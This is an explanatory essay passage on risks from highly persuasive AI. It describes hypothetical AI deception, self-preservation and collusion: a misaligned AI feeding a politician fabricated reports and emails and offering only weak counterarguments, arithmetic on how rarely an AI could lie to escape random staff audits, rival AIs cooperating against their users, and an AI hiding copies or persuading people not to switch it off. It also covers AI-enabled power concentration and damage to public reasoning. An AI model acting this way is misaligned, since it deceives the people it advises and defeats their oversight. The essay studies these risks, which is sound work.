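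There is almost no evidence on whether this would work. The experiments measured average changes of opinion among strangers who had nothing at stake, which tells us little about whether a particular general would sign an order. He has lawyers to advise him and a career to lose, so he should be harder to persuade than someone filling in a survey. But an AI could keep trying to persuade him for months, and could try to persuade his deputy if he refused.

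Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, so a chatbot can convince even a technically skilled insider. But convincing an insider may achieve little, since Google kept control of the system and dismissed him. Someone more senior might have been harder to overrule.

Researchers could study this by asking former officials to manage a simulated crisis for several days, each with an AI assistant. A random half of the assistants would have a hidden goal, such as getting the official to dismiss a certain colleague. With 50 officials in each group, the study would very probably detect an increase from 10% to 40% in the share who dismissed the colleague. People take more risks in a simulation than in office, so the result would be a rough guide at best.

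### Becoming a trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI might gain influence with very little argument. In its example, an AI tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The last time the politician ignored the AI's warning, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so they have reason to listen. The chief of staff has also noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank's report criticises his record, and angry emails demand the opposite of what he recommends. But AI wrote the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives only the weakest points.

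A customer knows that a salesman wants to sell something, but this politician has good reason to trust the AI, because it is usually right. Checking everything it says takes time, and a politician who does so may lose to a rival who doesn't. The politician's colleagues also trust the AI, so they may repeat its opinion when asked for a second one.

Some studies provide evidence on parts of this story. People already ask chatbots whom to vote for. In the investment game, a program learned to win players' trust before taking their money. Kalla's covert trial is weaker evidence against this route than against the first, because participants had used their chatbot for only eight weeks, and the chatbot tried to change their politics rather than advise them on their own work. No study described here has tested whether people accept an important false claim from an assistant that has been right for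 years.

The AI would have to limit itself to a few carefully chosen lies. Suppose an official acts on 1,000 recommendations a year and her staff check 5% of them at random. If one recommendation is false, the staff have a 5% chance of checking it, but if 20 are false, they have a 64% chance of checking at least one. An AI that lies once a year will therefore probably not be caught, unless the staff focus their checks on the decisions where a lie would do the most damage.

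### When rival persuaders help

Competition is a strong defence against an AI trying to sway the public, because equally matched campaigns largely cancel out. It could also protect officials, if a second AI that they trusted just as much told them that the first was lying.

But a rival AI can't rebut a lie it never sees, and an official's conversations with an assistant are usually private. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* therefore recommends having competing AIs check each other. It also recommends that governments avoid large shared memories, which would help copies of the same AI coordinate.

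An AI that could expose a lie might not do so. AIs with different goals could still cooperate against the people they advise. Two assistants from different companies may also run on the same model and repeat the same falsehood.

If one AI does accuse another, the official still has to decide which to believe. She might lose confidence in both, rely entirely on one, or treat the lie as an ordinary mistake. Distrusting both would protect her from their lies, but she would also lose their good advice while her competitors kept it.

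Rivals also have to be of similar strength. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes the head of an AI company becoming dictator. The AI Futures Project, which published it, says the scenario assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead. If several companies were closely matched, it would be harder for any one group to act alone against the government and the public.

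### Who would hold the power?

Even if an AI does all the persuading, someone else may hold the power. To hold it independently, the AI would need its own goals and some protection against being switched off. Caplan doubts it would have either, and asks when people have ever built a machine they couldn't turn off. Wiblin thinks an AI might hide copies of itself on computers around the world. It might also persuade the people who could switch it off not to, as Hinton warned.

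An AI that needs people to run its power stations would have to keep them cooperating until machines could replace them. This dependence wouldn't make it powerless, since dictators depend on people too, and some ruled until they died.

More immediately, persuasive AI could give power to the people who use it. Hackenburg and colleagues think it may strengthen those who already have the most resources, such as large companies, campaigns and states. These organizations could use AI to replace their professional persuaders, not just assist them.

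The companies that build the AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it. Suppose two political parties use the same model, and its maker allows it to argue for or against higher taxes but not for breaking up AI companies. The maker would have an advantage over both parties, even though neither would have one over the other. This could affect what governments do even if the model never made a false claim.

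Hackenburg and colleagues also see a more hopeful possibility, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Whether it does depends on whether those rivals are limited by money or by the number of people there are to persuade. Suppose a tenants' group has £1,000 to spend on persuading residents and a property developer has £100,000. Each conversation costs £5 for the persuader's time and £5 to reach the resident, so the group can afford 100 conversations and the developer 10,000. If AI makes the persuader's time free, both can afford twice as many, and the developer can still afford 100 times as many as the group. But if the town has only 10,000 residents, the developer could already talk to everyone, so only the group would reach more people.

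Larger companies may also train more persuasive models. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that a company training AI on many real users, for example to sell products, would get much better results than any hobbyist. That is plausible, but in the British experiments a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one after extra training. The big companies' more lasting advantage may be that they already have the users.

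Persuasion is only one ability that could give someone power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists it alongside weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and warns that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to all of them. Someone who could shut down an army's communications might need to persuade very few people.

### Worse collective judgment

Persuasive AI could also do harm without giving anyone control. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, speculated that it would make communities worse at working out what is true. He expected the damage to be real but not massive, because the tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too. He still thought it important, because a society that reasons badly will be slower to notice and solve its other problems. He put a 5% chance on this mattering even more than the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

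Kokotajlo thought political and religious movements would use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. He expected that people would find it harder to leave a movement, and that the movements with the most data and money would grow at the expense of the others.

Arguments would also become less useful as evidence. Suppose people can find a convincing argument for 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones. Someone who starts out 50% sure of a claim and hears a convincing argument for it should become 75% sure. If AI can produce convincing arguments for 95% of both true and false claims, hearing one should leave that person at 50%.

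People might sensibly respond to persuasive AI by ignoring arguments and trusting whoever seems to be on their side. This would protect them from clever falsehoods but also make it harder for anyone to show them they were wrong.

AI could instead improve public debate if what it says is more accurate than what people would otherwise have heard. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate. They also point out that people who hear many claims in quick succession may be unable to tell which ones matter. Even a good adviser poses a risk if everyone uses it, because everyone will make the same mistake when it is wrong.

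Changes in communication have done great damage before. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan said the printing press almost certainly caused Europe's wars of religion. Printers did not come to rule Europe as a result. Caplan doesn't expect AI to cause anything similar. He could imagine it doubling the upheaval caused by the internet, but he thinks people in rich countries love life too much to die for ideas. He accepts that someone might still start a nuclear war for reasons that make little sense to anyone else.
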